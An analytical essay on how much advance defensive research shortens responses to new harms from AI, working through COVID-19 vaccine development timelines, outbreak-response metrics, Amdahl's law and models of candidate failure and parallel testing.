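# Does Defensive Research Done in Advance Speed the Response to Harms from AI?

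## What a response to a new harm consists of

An AI system can cause a harm that nobody has dealt with before, or help a person cause one. Someone then has to notice the harm, work out what is happening and develop a countermeasure, which might be a vaccine, a software fix, a retrained model or a law. The countermeasure has to work and reach the people who need it. Researchers can do some of the research behind it before the harm occurs, but people disagree about how much time this saves.

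Much of the dispute is about vaccines, because their timelines are the best documented and people would also need them after a biological attack planned with AI's help. In *We Had the Vaccine the Whole Time*, Wallace-Wells (2020) pointed out that Moderna had finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. The economist John Cochrane, in a passage that Econlib reprinted in December 2020, said that people had been waiting only for the trials that the US drug regulator, the FDA, requires. On this view, designers work quickly once they know the threat, and the delay comes from testing, production and adoption, which research done beforehand does little to shorten. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that trying to predict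 electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile, and that people will prepare better for later stages of AI once the next one has arrived.

The other side answers that the vaccine's design took two days only because the research already existed. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers who worked on the Moderna vaccine, credits years of earlier work on MERS, a related coronavirus. Both claims can hold for the same vaccine. A 2020 blog post at The NESS made both, saying that the first injections could have gone out in March 2020 and that there was a vaccine to inject because Moderna had spent ten years on the technology. The two sides still disagree about where the next piece of work would save time, and that depends on what one counts as the response.

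### When the clock starts and stops

Response time means the time from the first occurrence of a harm until a countermeasure protects most of what is at risk. Published figures rarely measure this, and the measured time depends heavily on which start and end points are used.

The length of the response to COVID-19 depends on which events mark its start and end. The timeline on TechNet-21 dates the first report of the Wuhan outbreak to 31 December 2019 and the publication of the virus's sequence to 10 January 2020. Moderna's vaccine reached its first human trial 66 days after the sequence was published. The figure people usually quote is 326 days, which runs from the sequence to the emergency authorisation and first rollout of a vaccine that trials had shown to be safe and effective. Getting from the first report to one dose for 70% of American adults took more than 551 days. The White House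 had aimed to reach that level by 4 July 2021, but *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners*, in Science News, reports that it had already scaled back the goal by June. This measure covers only a single dose in one rich country. If earlier research saved 100 days, the response was about 23% shorter than it would otherwise have been on the 326-day measure, and about 15% shorter on the 551-day one.

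The 100 Days Mission, the best-known target for vaccine speed, does not count the time it takes to vaccinate most people. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the official definition, which runs from recognition of a pathogen with pandemic potential to a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and for manufacturing at scale. GloPID-R, a network of research funders, describes the same goal as running from the sequencing of the pathogen "and/or" recognition of the need for a vaccine to "initial availability". Readiness to manufacture and initial availability can be months apart.

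The start of a response is just as hard to date, because someone has to decide that a harm has been recognized. In Healio's *CEPI's moon shot* (2022), Melanie Saville of CEPI, the coalition that finances vaccines against epidemic threats, listed possible triggers for starting work, including confirmed spread between humans, severe disease and the failure of control measures. By the time control measures have failed, people have been falling ill for a while.

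Public health has one standard, called 7-1-7, that counts time from the first harm. Health authorities should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, report it within 1 day and complete the early response within 7 more. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a case study from Uganda, defines emergence as the day the first linked patient had symptoms if the disease is not normally present. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above their usual level by an amount fixed in advance.

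The 7-1-7 standard is hard to apply, partly because records often lack the necessary dates. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to mid-2025. Median time to detection was 0 days overall but 5 days for dangerous or emerging diseases, the group closest to a new threat. Only 58% of the events had dates complete enough to assess against all the targets. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that officials in South Sudan could assess nine outbreaks from between 2013 and July 2023, and only two of those had complete dates. If dates are missing for cholera, they will probably be missing for a new kind of AI-enabled fraud. The 7-1-7 targets also end with early actions such as starting an investigation, which happen well before most people are safe.

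The response to a new harm should be timed from what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the "initial harm", the first damaging event that results from a use of the system. With AI and software, public disclosure is a convenient starting point because it has a date, but the harm may be older. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. If he is right, a model can do damage while its developer is still training it, and timing the response from release or from the press report leaves out that earlier period.

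### The six stages

Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues describe the vaccine response as a "chain of interdependent functions" and group its functions into detection, development and deployment readiness. These groups are too broad for working out what research can speed up, so this section divides the chain into six stages.

Detection ends when someone able to act knows that something is wrong. For new viruses, detection includes moving specimens, because outbreaks usually begin in low- and middle-income countries and the laboratories that can develop a vaccine are often elsewhere (Graham, Mascola and Fauci, 2018, *Novel Vaccine Technologies*). Detection does not guarantee action. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people might react minimally or counterproductively even to a large and fairly unambiguous AI warning, and compares this with the handling of COVID-19.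 This forecast rests on an analogy, but it is a fair reminder that time can pass between detection and the rest of the response.

Understanding a new harm means finding its cause and how it works. For a viral disease, this means identifying the virus and which of its proteins the immune system should attack. Design uses that knowledge to produce a candidate countermeasure. For most of the history of vaccines, researchers did both at once through years of trial and error, because each virus needed its own method of cultivation and its own animal models.

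Testing and approval traditionally took the longest. Graham and colleagues put early human trials at several years and efficacy testing plus registration at another 5 to 10, within a typical total of 15 to 20 years from discovery of a virus to an available vaccine. Production means making enough copies, first a small batch for the initial trial and then doses for everybody. Scott Sumner, commenting on the Econlib post, objected that Moderna could not have sold anything in January 2020 because even the small trial batch took about a month. Rollout is the work of getting the finished product into use.

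The stages can overlap. Moderna began manufacturing trial doses within five days of the sequence's release, alongside the animal studies, and some companies were making doses for the public while the large trials were still running. Adding up the lengths of the stages therefore overstates the total time.

| Stage | Vaccine | Software patch | Corrected AI model | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Clinics notice unexplained cases | Someone finds a vulnerability, or an attack that uses it | Users, testers or the developer notice bad behaviour | Victims, reporters or officials notice a pattern |
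| Understanding | Sequencing the virus and choosing a target protein | Reproducing the fault and tracing it in the code | Reproducing the behaviour and looking for its cause in training or instructions | Working out who is responsible and why existing law fails |
| Design | Building the target into a delivery system | Writing the new code | Changing training data, rewards, filters or instructions | Drafting the text |
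| Testing and approval | Animal studies, human trials, regulator's review | Checking that the fix works and breaks nothing else | Repeating safety and capability tests; the decision to release | Consultation, amendment, votes |
| Production | Manufacturing doses | Packaging the update; copies cost almost nothing | The full training run, then loading the model onto servers | Writing guidance, hiring enforcers |
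| Rollout | Vaccinating people | Every owner installs the update | The developer replaces the model it serves; published copies stay as they were | Entry into force, compliance, enforcement |

Production is difficult for vaccines but almost effortless for a software patch. The rollout of a fix to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may never finish, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Most of the time it takes to pass a law can come before anyone votes. ASU Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) judged that established frameworks for governing new technology rely on slow consultation and assume time to think, and that they may be structurally inadequate if AI moves as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. So a finding that research saves time on vaccines applies to these other responses only if the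 same stage is slow for them too.

### Four kinds of work done in advance

At least four different things are called "preparation" or "research", and they affect different stages of a response, though people on both sides talk about them as one thing.

General knowledge is understanding of a whole class of threats. The spike protein on a coronavirus changes shape as it fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. Corbett and colleagues had found two small substitutions that hold the protein in that shape in MERS and two other coronaviruses. When the new virus appeared, they made the same substitutions within a day, without further experiments. Such knowledge shortens the time needed to understand a threat and design a response.

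A prototype countermeasure is a working defence against a threat similar to the new one. The same team had already put the stabilised MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine (mRNA carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery) and shown that it protected mice from a lethal dose of the virus. They call this strategy the prototype-pathogen approach, which means studying one virus in a family closely enough that the findings transfer to an unknown virus in the same family. A prototype shortens design, and it can shorten early testing because developers start with evidence that the method works against a similar threat.

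Tests done before a threat appears shorten the testing and approval needed afterward. They help most with a platform technology, a reusable method in which only one component changes from threat to threat. Graham and colleagues explain that safety data from one vaccine on a platform can support the next, because the production process and quality checks stay the same. Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, want developers to take libraries of vaccines through the first phases of human trials before any outbreak. Developers would still have to show that the new vaccine works against the new virus.

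Existing capacity, most of which is not research, includes factories, trial sites, update channels, standing funds and agreed procedures. It shortens production and rollout. It also shortens testing when the delay comes from waiting for volunteers or trial doses.

The claim that research does nothing about the testing delay is roughly true of general knowledge but false of tests already run, so the distinction partly resolves the original argument. It also makes some of the evidence harder to interpret. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues conclude that the main barriers to a 100-day vaccine are "often operational rather than technical". This does not clearly favour capacity over research, because the top priority in their exercise combined trial funding and manufacturing readiness with vaccine-design tools and libraries of prototype vaccines. Their evidence is also informed opinion, from 11 interviews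 and a scenario exercise with health and defence leaders who were looking for things to fund jointly.

For an AI model, the four would roughly be knowledge of how training produces a certain kind of misbehaviour, a correction that has worked on a deliberately flawed model, a set of evaluations with known results, and the staff and computing power to retrain at short notice.

### Three kinds of harm

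In misuse, a person does the harm and AI makes it easier. The countermeasure often doesn't involve the AI system, because people need the vaccine or the patch whoever designed the attack. Jane Halton, who chairs CEPI's board, writes in her introduction to the report by Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues that natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks will all require the same response systems. That seems right for factories and trial sites, but it is less obvious for general scientific knowledge, because an attacker can choose a pathogen that research done in advance does not cover.

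AI systems can also act wrongly without anyone intending the damage. In these cases the developer may be able to change the system directly and usually holds most of the evidence, which can make the response very quick. But detection may then depend on the company with the most to lose if the harm is discovered.

Gradual social harm, such as people handing more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, has no first case, so response time is undefined unless someone chooses a threshold. One workable threshold, which the 7-1-7 rule uses for diseases that are always present, is a rise above the usual level by an amount fixed beforehand. This requires measuring the usual level before the rise, and such measurement may be the most useful advance work for this kind of harm.

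### Would it have been slower without the research?

Saying that research saved time means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how 2020 would have gone without the MERS work, and it isn't even clear which alternative to imagine. The MERS programme ran from 2013 to 2019, but that doesn't mean it saved six years. Without it, far more scientists with far more money would have started on the same problem in January 2020. The time saved is however long they would have needed, minus any of that time that would have overlapped with a slower part of the response.

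Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, but none is decisive. One is a series of similar cases. The US government's Vaccine Research Center made DNA vaccines against SARS in 2003, two influenza strains in 2005 and 2009, and Zika in 2016. Graham and colleagues report that the time from choosing the genetic sequence to the first human trial fell from 20 months to slightly more than 3 over that series. These cases are unusually easy to compare because one centre made all the vaccines and they were all of one type. However, gene synthesis also became faster and cheaper in those years and the staff gained practice, so research on viruses cannot explain the whole reduction. The measured times also end at the first human trial, so they cannot show that anyone would have been protected sooner.

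Another way to estimate the time saved is to compare development with that of a different product. Science News estimated that the COVID-19 vaccines saved 1,437 days on recruitment, results and review. For recruitment, it compared Pfizer's trial, which enrolled more than 43,000 people in just under 16 weeks, with a rabies vaccine trial that took 813 days to enrol 101. The article puts the difference at roughly 730 days, although 813 days less 16 weeks is about 700. The bigger problem is that the rabies trial lacked the urgency of a pandemic, so the difference reflects urgency and is very little evidence of the effect of research.

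Experiments can isolate one ingredient of a response. Corbett and colleagues gave mice MERS vaccines with and without the stabilising substitutions, and the stabilised version produced the stronger immune response. This is close to a direct test of the earlier discovery's value, but it measures the vaccine's quality, not the days saved. Without the discovery, a developer might have been just as fast but produced a weaker vaccine.

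Slides published by the National Academies show a prototype-pathogen plan drafted in May 2015, a research agreement with Moderna in February 2017 and a joint meeting on pandemic manufacturing on 30 September 2019. Knowledge and manufacturing arrangements were both in place before the virus appeared, so the 66 days to a first trial cannot be credited to either alone. The people giving this account also have a stake in it. Graham and Mascola were calling for advance work on every virus family in 2018, and both co-wrote the 2020 paper that presents the vaccine as proof of the idea. Their dates can be checked and their experiments look sound, but the claim that the vaccine would have taken longer without the advance work needs support from cases they did not pick, including those where the research existed and the vaccine still came late.

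## How much time is saved when one stage gets shorter

Suppose that research done years earlier saves a team facing a new virus the 300 days it would have needed to understand it. People may not get a vaccine 300 days sooner, because the gain also depends on how long the other stages take, which of them run at the same time, and how often a candidate fails its tests. Most of this can be worked out with simple arithmetic. The worked examples use invented figures to keep the sums easy, and real figures come with a named source.

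### Stages in a row

Suppose a response takes 300 days for understanding, 10 for design, 200 for testing and 150 for production, leaving out detection and rollout. If each stage starts only when the previous one has finished, the total is 660 days. A team that already has the knowledge skips the first 300 days and needs 360. If that team also has a tool that makes design ten times faster, design takes 1 day instead of 10, and the total falls by nine days to 351.

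Let f be the share of the total time that one stage takes. Removing the stage leaves 1 − f of the time, so shortening it can make the response at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. For the understanding stage, f is 300/660, or about 0.45, and the limit is 1.83. For the design stage, once the team has the knowledge, f is 10/360, so even a perfect design tool could make the response only 1.03 times as fast. If a stage instead becomes k times as fast, the response takes (1 − f) + f/k of the original time.

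Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) was arguing with people who expected large gains from linking many processors. He estimated that managing data took up about 40% of the instructions computers executed, that a dedicated machine might halve this, and that processors probably couldn't share the work. If 20% of the work stays at its old speed, the machine can become at most five times faster, however fast it does the rest. That is the bottom of Amdahl's range of five to seven. His paper contains no equations, and the formula came later.

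The law also applies to other kinds of work. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies it to chip design, where removing a stage that takes 20% of a sequential process makes the whole at most 1.25 times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents, where the part of a task that needs a person to think through something new limits the gain, no matter how many agents take on the rest. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck. It also reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the bottleneck in cyber defence has moved from finding flaws to patching them. Anthropic is describing its own product, but these shifts are what one would expect when a single stage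 speeds up a lot.

It is safer to measure testing in days than as a percentage of the response. Once the team has the knowledge, testing makes up 56% of the response instead of 30%, but it still takes 200 days. Cutting 20 days from it saves 20 days in both cases.

### Stages that overlap

When stages overlap, the total time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of stages in which each has to wait for the one before. Shortening a stage outside that chain saves no time.

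If the team starts making doses as soon as it has a design, testing and production run side by side and take 200 days together instead of 350. This shortens the response from 660 days to 510. Production now finishes 50 days before testing, so a factory that works twice as fast makes no difference. Faster testing still helps, but only for the first 50 days it saves, because beyond that production takes longer than testing.

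Overlap between stages can also remove most of the time that research saves. In this example, doses are again produced only after testing, but no factory exists, and building one takes 500 days from the first alarm. Meanwhile, the scientists need 510 days for understanding, design and testing, so production starts on day 510 and ends on day 660, as before. If earlier research removes the 300 days of understanding, the vaccine passes its tests on day 210, but production can't start until the factory is ready on day 500. The response then takes 650 days, so the research saves only 10 days. An existing factory without the research would save nothing, since the scientists would still need 510 days. Having both would save 300 days, and in a case like this there is no sensible way to divide the credit between research and preparation.

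Making doses during testing saves time but risks money, because some candidates fail. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that manufacturers typically don't expand production until they know a vaccine works and have approval to sell it. To avoid that delay, COVAX, which bought COVID-19 vaccines on behalf of many countries, paid for production capacity before the efficacy results. If each candidate has a one in four chance of success and the buyer prepares production for every candidate it tests, it pays for four production lines, on average, for each one it uses.

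Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, modelled this trade. The time gained is the shorter of the wait for approval and the time needed to build up manufacturing. (Their appendix swaps the two cases, but the values they chose fit this rule.) They put the gain at 3 to 6 months. They also explain why companies won't take enough of the risk themselves. Raising the world's capacity in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth an estimated $1.75 trillion to society, but would have earned the makers only about $30 billion in extra revenue. They therefore wanted governments to pay for most of the capacity in advance but leave companies some of the cost, so that those with hopeless candidates would not take part.

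### Candidates that fail

The 660 days assumed that the first candidate works. Usually it might not, and this changes the answer more than anything so far.

Let each candidate take d days to design and t days to test, and let it succeed with probability p. If it fails, the team designs another. Call the expected time until one succeeds E. The team always spends d + t days on the first candidate. With probability 1 − p that candidate fails, and the team is back where it started, facing the same expected wait. So

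E = (d + t) + (1 − p)E, which gives E = (d + t)/p.

If each candidate takes 10 days to design and 200 to test, d + t is 210 days. The expected time is 840 days at p = 0.25 and 280 days at p = 0.75, so raising p saves 560 days. Making design instantaneous at p = 0.25 would save only 40.

Knowledge can therefore save testing time without making any test shorter, because the team runs fewer tests that fail. Expected testing time falls from 800 days to 267 when p rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Most of the benefit of research may come from raising p rather than reducing d, which people overlook when they conclude from Moderna's two days of design that research has little left to speed up. When the other stages are added in sequence, the response takes 1,290 days at p = 0.25. Research that removes the 300 days of understanding and raises p to 0.75 reduces the total to 430 days.

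The formula holds only if a bad candidate takes as long to fail as a good one takes to pass. If bad candidates fail sooner, raising p saves less time. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures before a success, which is three at p = 0.25 and one third at p = 0.75. If each failure takes only 70 days, 10 for design and 60 for testing, the expected times are 420 and 233 days, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.75 saves 187 days instead of 560. For a software patch that fails within an hour, p matters only if it is very low. It matters most when a candidate can seem to work for months before it fails.

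Vaccines are in that position. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an analysis by Wong and colleagues in which 33.4% of vaccine candidates for infectious diseases that began human trials reached approval. Phase II, the middle phase of human trials, had the lowest success rate, at 58.2%. So p is low enough to matter, and many candidates fail after the early trials.

Whether knowledge raises p in practice is harder to establish, and the best measurement comes from drug development. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. A pairing had genetic support if variants of the gene for that target were associated in humans with a similar disease or trait. Programmes with such support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market. In most areas of medicine, the advantage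 was largest in phases II and III, where trials test whether the drug works, and smallest in phase I, which mainly tests safety. If about 10% of programmes succeed without genetic support and 26% succeed with it, the average number of attempts per success falls from ten to about four.

Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the result closely from the same data. When they substituted other records of drug trials, the ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 2.9. At a ratio of 1.5, the average number of attempts falls only to about seven. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size depends on which records are used. The result is also limited as evidence about advance research, because most of the genetic findings came after the drug programmes had begun. They are a fair test of whether the knowledge predicts success, but a poor test of whether developers who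 have it make better choices.

General scientific progress has a much less encouraging record. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) points out that drugs were more likely to fail in clinical development than in the 1970s, despite huge gains in science and technology. It concludes that something powerful must have cancelled the gains, or that many of them were illusory. Better design tools don't necessarily raise p at the stage where candidates usually fail, either. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis of molecules from companies built around AI. About 80 to 90% passed phase 1, well above the historical average, but only about 40% passed phase 2, which is close to the average. The analysis covered only around sixty molecules, so the phase 2 figure could change. Still, the results fit the idea that AI has become good at designing molecules with drug-like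 properties, while nobody has yet become better at choosing targets. For a new harm, research is likely to raise p when it answers the question that candidates usually fail on.

### Testing several candidates at once

A team without the knowledge can gain some of the same speed by testing several candidates in parallel. If each of five candidates has a 25% chance of working and their results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.75^5, or about 24%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 76%, close to that of a single candidate at p = 0.75. If all five fail, the team starts again with five more.

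| Approach | Chance of success within 210 days | Expected days | Expected number of candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, p = 0.25 | 25% | 840 | 4 |
| One at a time, p = 0.75 | 75% | 280 | 1.3 |
| Five at once, each p = 0.25 | 76% | 275 | 6.6 |

Having the five candidates saves as much time as having the knowledge, but it requires about five times as many tests. The extra testing is a minor burden for software and a major one when each test is a trial with thousands of volunteers.

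This also makes the fast design tool useful. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a reply to Amdahl, which holds that extra capacity can be used to do more in the same time. A tool that designs a candidate in one day saves only nine days on one candidate, but a small team could use it to have five ready within a week. Testing then becomes the limit. Wang makes the same point about chips, where AI agents can generate more variants than engineers and their software have time to check. If the team can test only two candidates at once, each round has a 44% chance of success and the expected time is 480 days, however many designs are waiting.

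Parallel candidates are a much weaker substitute when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose all five vaccines target the same viral protein, there is a 50% chance it is the right one, and, if it is, each vaccine has a 50% chance of working. Each candidate still has a 25% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 48%, instead of the 76% it would be if they failed independently. Adding more candidates barely helps, because the chance can never exceed 50%. If the protein is wrong, further rounds will keep failing until somebody questions the choice.

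Ahuja and colleagues included these shared risks in their model. As of August 2020, they gave a 90% chance that a COVID-19 vaccine was feasible at all, 60% that RNA vaccines as a group would work, 80% for the particular type of RNA vaccine and 50% for an individual candidate in phase III. Multiplying these gives one candidate a 22% chance of success. Five candidates of the same type would have a 70% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but the shared risks reduce it to 42%. The estimates were judgements informed by experts and past trials. Several vaccines succeeded, including the mRNA ones. The economists later wrote that this may have been luck, or that they may have misjudged the chances or how strongly the candidates' results were linked.

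Correlation also reduces what a team gains by improving each candidate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) gives the example of 40 start-ups that each have a 2% chance of becoming a huge success. Doubling that chance to 4% cuts the risk of having no winner from 44.5% to 19.6% if the start-ups are independent, but only from 54.6% to 33.4% if their outcomes are correlated. For the five vaccines that share a protein, raising each one's own chance from 50% to 75% lifts the chance of at least one success only from 48% to just under 50%. Research that establishes beforehand that the protein is the right one lifts it to 97%. So parallel testing doesn't make advance research redundant, and it works best after research has resolved the uncertainty the candidates share.

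AI-written countermeasures may have this weakness. Wang warns that different AI agents can share training data, assumptions or a mistaken specification, so approval from several of them adds less confidence in a design than it seems to. The same would apply to five patches from closely related models.

### What a day is worth when harm is growing

How much harm a saved day prevents depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a new kind of attack has hurt 10 people by day 0, the total doubles every 30 days, and the countermeasure stops all further harm on the day it arrives.

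Sixty days is two doublings, so a response that arrives 60 days sooner always prevents three quarters of the harm, but the number of people spared depends on how long the response would otherwise have taken. If it would have taken 120 days, arriving 60 days sooner cuts the total from 160 people to 40, sparing 120. If it would have taken 360 days, arriving 60 days sooner cuts the total from 40,960 to 10,240, sparing 30,720, or 256 times as many. Arriving a single day sooner prevents about 2.3% of the final total.

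In this model, saving a day early in the response matters as much as saving one later, even though fewer people are suffering at that point. If detection and production are both on the critical path, cutting a day from detection, when there are ten victims, ends the response a day sooner, and so does cutting a day from production, when there are thousands.

Growth also makes the average response time a poor guide to the harm done. One failed candidate adds 210 days, during which the harm doubles seven times, to 128 times its earlier level. A plan that is faster on average but sometimes needs three attempts can therefore lead to far more harm than a slightly slower plan that rarely fails. This favours raising p or testing candidates in parallel over cutting a few days from each attempt.

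Harm can't keep doubling indefinitely. If only 20,000 people are at risk, all of them have been harmed by about day 330, so cutting a response from 420 days to 360 helps nobody. Growth can also stall and resume as people change their behaviour. In July 2020, when many areas appeared to have flattened the curve, Ahuja and colleagues assumed that half the harm would be gone by other means before a vaccine arrived. By December infections were at a record high, and they called their assumption too optimistic. Their model used a steady monthly loss, so each month saved has roughly the same value. At the rates they gave for January 2021, about 300,000 deaths and $500 billion of lost output a month, a response two months faster would save up to 600,000 lives and $1 trillion if it stopped the losses immediately.

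In practice the losses stop gradually. The epidemiological models that Ahuja and colleagues drew on suggest that vaccinating the first 20% of people, starting with those at highest risk, achieves over 80% of the reduction in deaths. Getting the first doses out sooner can therefore prevent more deaths than finishing vaccination sooner, even if the response time barely changes.

### What one would have to measure

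Applying this to a real harm requires the start and end dates of each stage. A total such as 326 days is not enough, because a few slow stages and many fast ones can add up to the same number. It also requires knowing how much extra people would have shortened the research if nobody had done it in advance. That depends on the research's serial depth, which is the number of steps that must be done one after another.

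Measuring overlap requires knowing what each stage was waiting for. Two projects with the same dates can have different critical paths if one was waiting for trial results and the other for a factory. Records of what happened also don't show which stages could have started earlier if someone had been willing to risk the money. For a growing harm, we need both the doubling time and the number of people or systems at risk, because that number determines when faster responses stop being worth more.

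The probability of success, p, is the hardest to estimate. The estimate has to count every candidate that people tried, including failures such as vaccines abandoned in the laboratory, which may have left no public record. The choice of records can matter more than anything else. When Kostiuk and colleagues replaced the genetic evidence in their comparison, the estimated advantage changed by 5 to 11%. When they replaced the trial records, it changed by 92 to 105%. It would also help to know p for teams with the advance research and for similar teams without it, and whether their candidates tend to fail together.

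## Where the time went in developing the COVID-19 vaccines

Both sides of the argument cite Moderna's vaccine, mRNA-1273, whose development is unusually easy to date. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 343 days later. The better-known figure of 326 days is for the fastest vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. CEPI's *100 Days Report* (2022) gives a range of 326 to 706 days for the COVID-19 vaccines it examined.

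| What happened | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the antigen, the protein the vaccine shows to the immune system | 10 to 12 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making trial doses, animal tests, permission for the first trial | 12 January to 16 March | 64 | 18.7% |
| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 38.8% |
| Phase 3 trial and the FDA's review | 27 July to 18 December | 144 | 42.0% |

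Scientists at NIH, a US government agency, worked with Moderna to design a vaccine in less than 48 hours, according to NIH's *A Record-Breaking Sprint to Create a COVID-19 Vaccine*. About 81% of the development time came after the first volunteer's injection.

Manufacturing took most of the time before the trial's first injection. Watson (2020), a Moderna consultant, counts 63 days in the slides *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time*, starting on 13 January, when Moderna finalised the sequence. Making and checking the doses took 42 days, and the regulator's review and the start of the trial took the other 21. The animal tests ran at the same time. Corbett and colleagues received vaccine for their mice 25 days after the virus's sequence came out, and 15 days later they knew that the mice had responded. The doses for humans weren't ready until about day 45, so faster mouse results would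 not have started the trial sooner.

Some of the next 133 days were spent waiting for volunteers' immune systems to respond. In the first trial, 45 adults received two injections 28 days apart. Fewer than half had antibodies that blocked the virus in the main laboratory test after the first injection, but all did after the second. Moderna saved some time by overlapping the trials. It began phase 2 on 29 May, before the last phase 1 volunteers had reached their day-57 check, and phase 3 followed 59 days later. A vaccine that needed only one injection could have saved up to four weeks in each trial.

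In phase 3, researchers vaccinate half of a large group and wait for enough people to catch the disease. Moderna's human trials took 258 of the 343 days, or 75%. The FDA then reviewed the results in 19 days, less than 6% of the total. Cochrane's claim that people were waiting for the trials therefore describes most of 2020 fairly well, as long as it isn't taken to mean that paperwork caused the delay.

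### From authorisation to most people being vaccinated

Authorisation alone protected almost nobody. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 8 December 2021, 698 days after the sequence was published, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with 50.1% in upper-middle-income countries, 29.8% in lower-middle-income countries and 3.57% in low-income countries.

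Upper-middle-income countries therefore needed about 23 months from the sequence to vaccinate half their people, and rich countries needed somewhat less. Most people in poorer countries were still unvaccinated. These figures are shares of the whole population. The shares of adults would be higher, but still below 10% in the poorest countries, where about half the people are children. Watson and colleagues attribute much of this to scarce supply. Rich countries had bought a large share of the doses, manufacturers delivered less to COVAX than they had promised, and some doses arrived close to their expiry date. Many people also refused the vaccine.

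"Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination" estimates that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in that year. If every low-income country had reached the World Health Organization's target of 40% coverage by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in those countries. Better vaccine design would have done little for countries that couldn't get the doses. The model assumes that governments and people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, so the totals are probably too high.

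### What the two days of design rested on

The research behind the design began with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common virus that can kill infants. In a 1966 trial, an experimental vaccine made from killed RSV worsened the disease, and two infants died. According to NIH, Barney Graham, who later helped design the Moderna vaccine, eventually found two reasons for the failure. The vaccine had provoked something like an allergic response. Killing the virus had also changed the shape of the protein it uses to fuse with cells, so the body made antibodies that stuck to the virus but didn't block infection.

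Like the coronavirus spike, this protein changes shape as it fuses with a cell, and it can snap into the later shape at any moment. Nobody knew what the earlier shape looked like until Jason McLellan, a structural biologist who had joined Graham's institute in 2008, captured it with X-rays. He then altered the protein so that it stayed in that shape. *They spent 12 years solving a puzzle* (Kramer, 2020) reports that in animals the altered protein produced 50 times the neutralising power of anything Graham had tested before. In human trials described in *Rapid (and Precise) COVID-19 Vaccine Development* (Graham, 2021), antibodies rose roughly 14-fold with the earlier shape and roughly twofold with the later one.

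McLellan and Graham next tried the same approach on MERS but got stuck, and they made progress partly by chance. A researcher in Graham's laboratory came back from Saudi Arabia with what everybody assumed was MERS, but it turned out to be HKU1, a coronavirus that causes colds and is much easier to work with. Coronavirus spikes don't crystallise well, which ruled out the X-ray method, so McLellan went to a laboratory that could photograph frozen proteins with an electron microscope. From the HKU1 images, he and Nianshuang Wang made educated guesses about how to hold the MERS spike still. The substitutions that worked were two prolines, which are rigid amino acids, so they called the change 2P. They filed for a patent in 2017.

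Much of this work had to be done in sequence. The group had to know that the earlier shape mattered before looking for it in coronaviruses, and it needed the HKU1 images before it could find the prolines.

A vaccine also has to get the antigen into the body. Moderna used mRNA, but cells treat foreign mRNA as a sign of infection, and enzymes quickly break it down. Researchers had found that they could reduce the cells' reaction by replacing uridine, one of mRNA's four building blocks, with a slightly different molecule. Moderna replaced all of the uridine. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms* notes that some changes of this kind reduce the amount of protein that cells make. The vaccine also needed lipid nanoparticles, tiny bubbles of fat that protect the mRNA on its way into the cell. Six years of trials of patisiran, a drug for a rare nerve disease, had already shown that RNA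 in these bubbles could be safe for people.

Moderna had also tested its own version on people. By May 2020, according to Watson, it had enrolled more than 1,500 volunteers in eleven earlier vaccine trials, with doses of up to 400 micrograms, and had found antibodies against all eight of the viruses for which results were available. The highest dose in the first COVID-19 trial was 250 micrograms, which was within that range. The company used the same lipids, building blocks and manufacturing process for each vaccine. It was also preparing a trial of a Nipah virus vaccine with Graham's laboratory, which had held monthly calls with its academic partners for years. These working relationships count as capacity because they saved time without adding to knowledge of coronaviruses.

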